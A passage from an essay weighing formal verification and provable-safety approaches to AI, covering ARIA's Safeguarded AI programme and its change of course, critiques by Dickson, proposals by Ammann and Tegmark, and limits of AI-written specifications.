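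Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA also funds some of the work on differentiable logics, including a grant to Capucci and colleagues for Quantitative Linear Logic. The programme has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that there was little point in paying a team to develop special ones. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

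Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she also concedes that an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. Power grids and medical devices remain on the list for later. The change of course is weak evidence about whether guarantees for the physical world are possible, because ARIA made it for other reasons and before trying such guarantees at scale.

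Andrew Dickson thinks these methods mostly can't reach language models and AI agents. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, no one could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong proof. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same argument about biology, saying that one proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Social harm looks even harder to rule out by proof, since nobody has equations for how a persuasive message spreads.

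One reply in the online discussion of Dickson's essay is that we don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design systems so that their safety is provable, as programmers already do with critical software. This is a good answer for a firewall but a weak one for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the chatbot's safety depends partly on the patient, who isn't part of the design.

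Ammann's plan has a different answer to the objection about incomplete knowledge. A world model can include its own uncertainty, for example as a range of probabilities, and a monitor can raise an alarm when observations stop matching the model. The specification can then limit risk relative to doing nothing, rather than require zero risk. This reduces the need for a complete science. But the wider the range, the fewer actions anyone can prove safe, and the range has to include the true probability. Engineers can test whether it does for a power grid, but I can't see how they would test it for the effects of a biology answer on a stranger with unknown aims, which is where the critics' case is strongest.

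In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark suggests replacing a trained network with ordinary code. A program extracts what the network has learned and rewrites it as code, which a proof tool then checks. In Tegmark's toy example, the network had learned to add, and the proof covered all numbers, not just those in the training data. The proof relies on having a specification of addition, but most tasks people use language models for have no specification.

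Machine-checked proofs about ordinary software are becoming easier to produce because AI models can now write them. As an example of the benefits of verified software, Ammann cites a helicopter whose verified components withstood sustained attack by testers. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours such software, but argues that it cannot replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

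Such proofs are possible where we already have a specification. "The program never crashes with a memory error" is a sensible requirement for almost any library, as local robustness is for almost any classifier, but neither property establishes whether the system does its job well. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply the missing formula for a network. As Ammann notes, it also concentrates trust in the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to check more carefully.

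AI can also help write the formulas, with mixed results so far. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), language models wrote rules that served as semantic losses for training other networks on 18 tasks. Correct rules helped noticeably on sudoku but hardly mattered on most other tasks. One generated rule reduced a network's compliance with the intended rule by 23 percentage points. A verifier would not have caught the mistake in that rule, because it only checks the network against the formula it is given.
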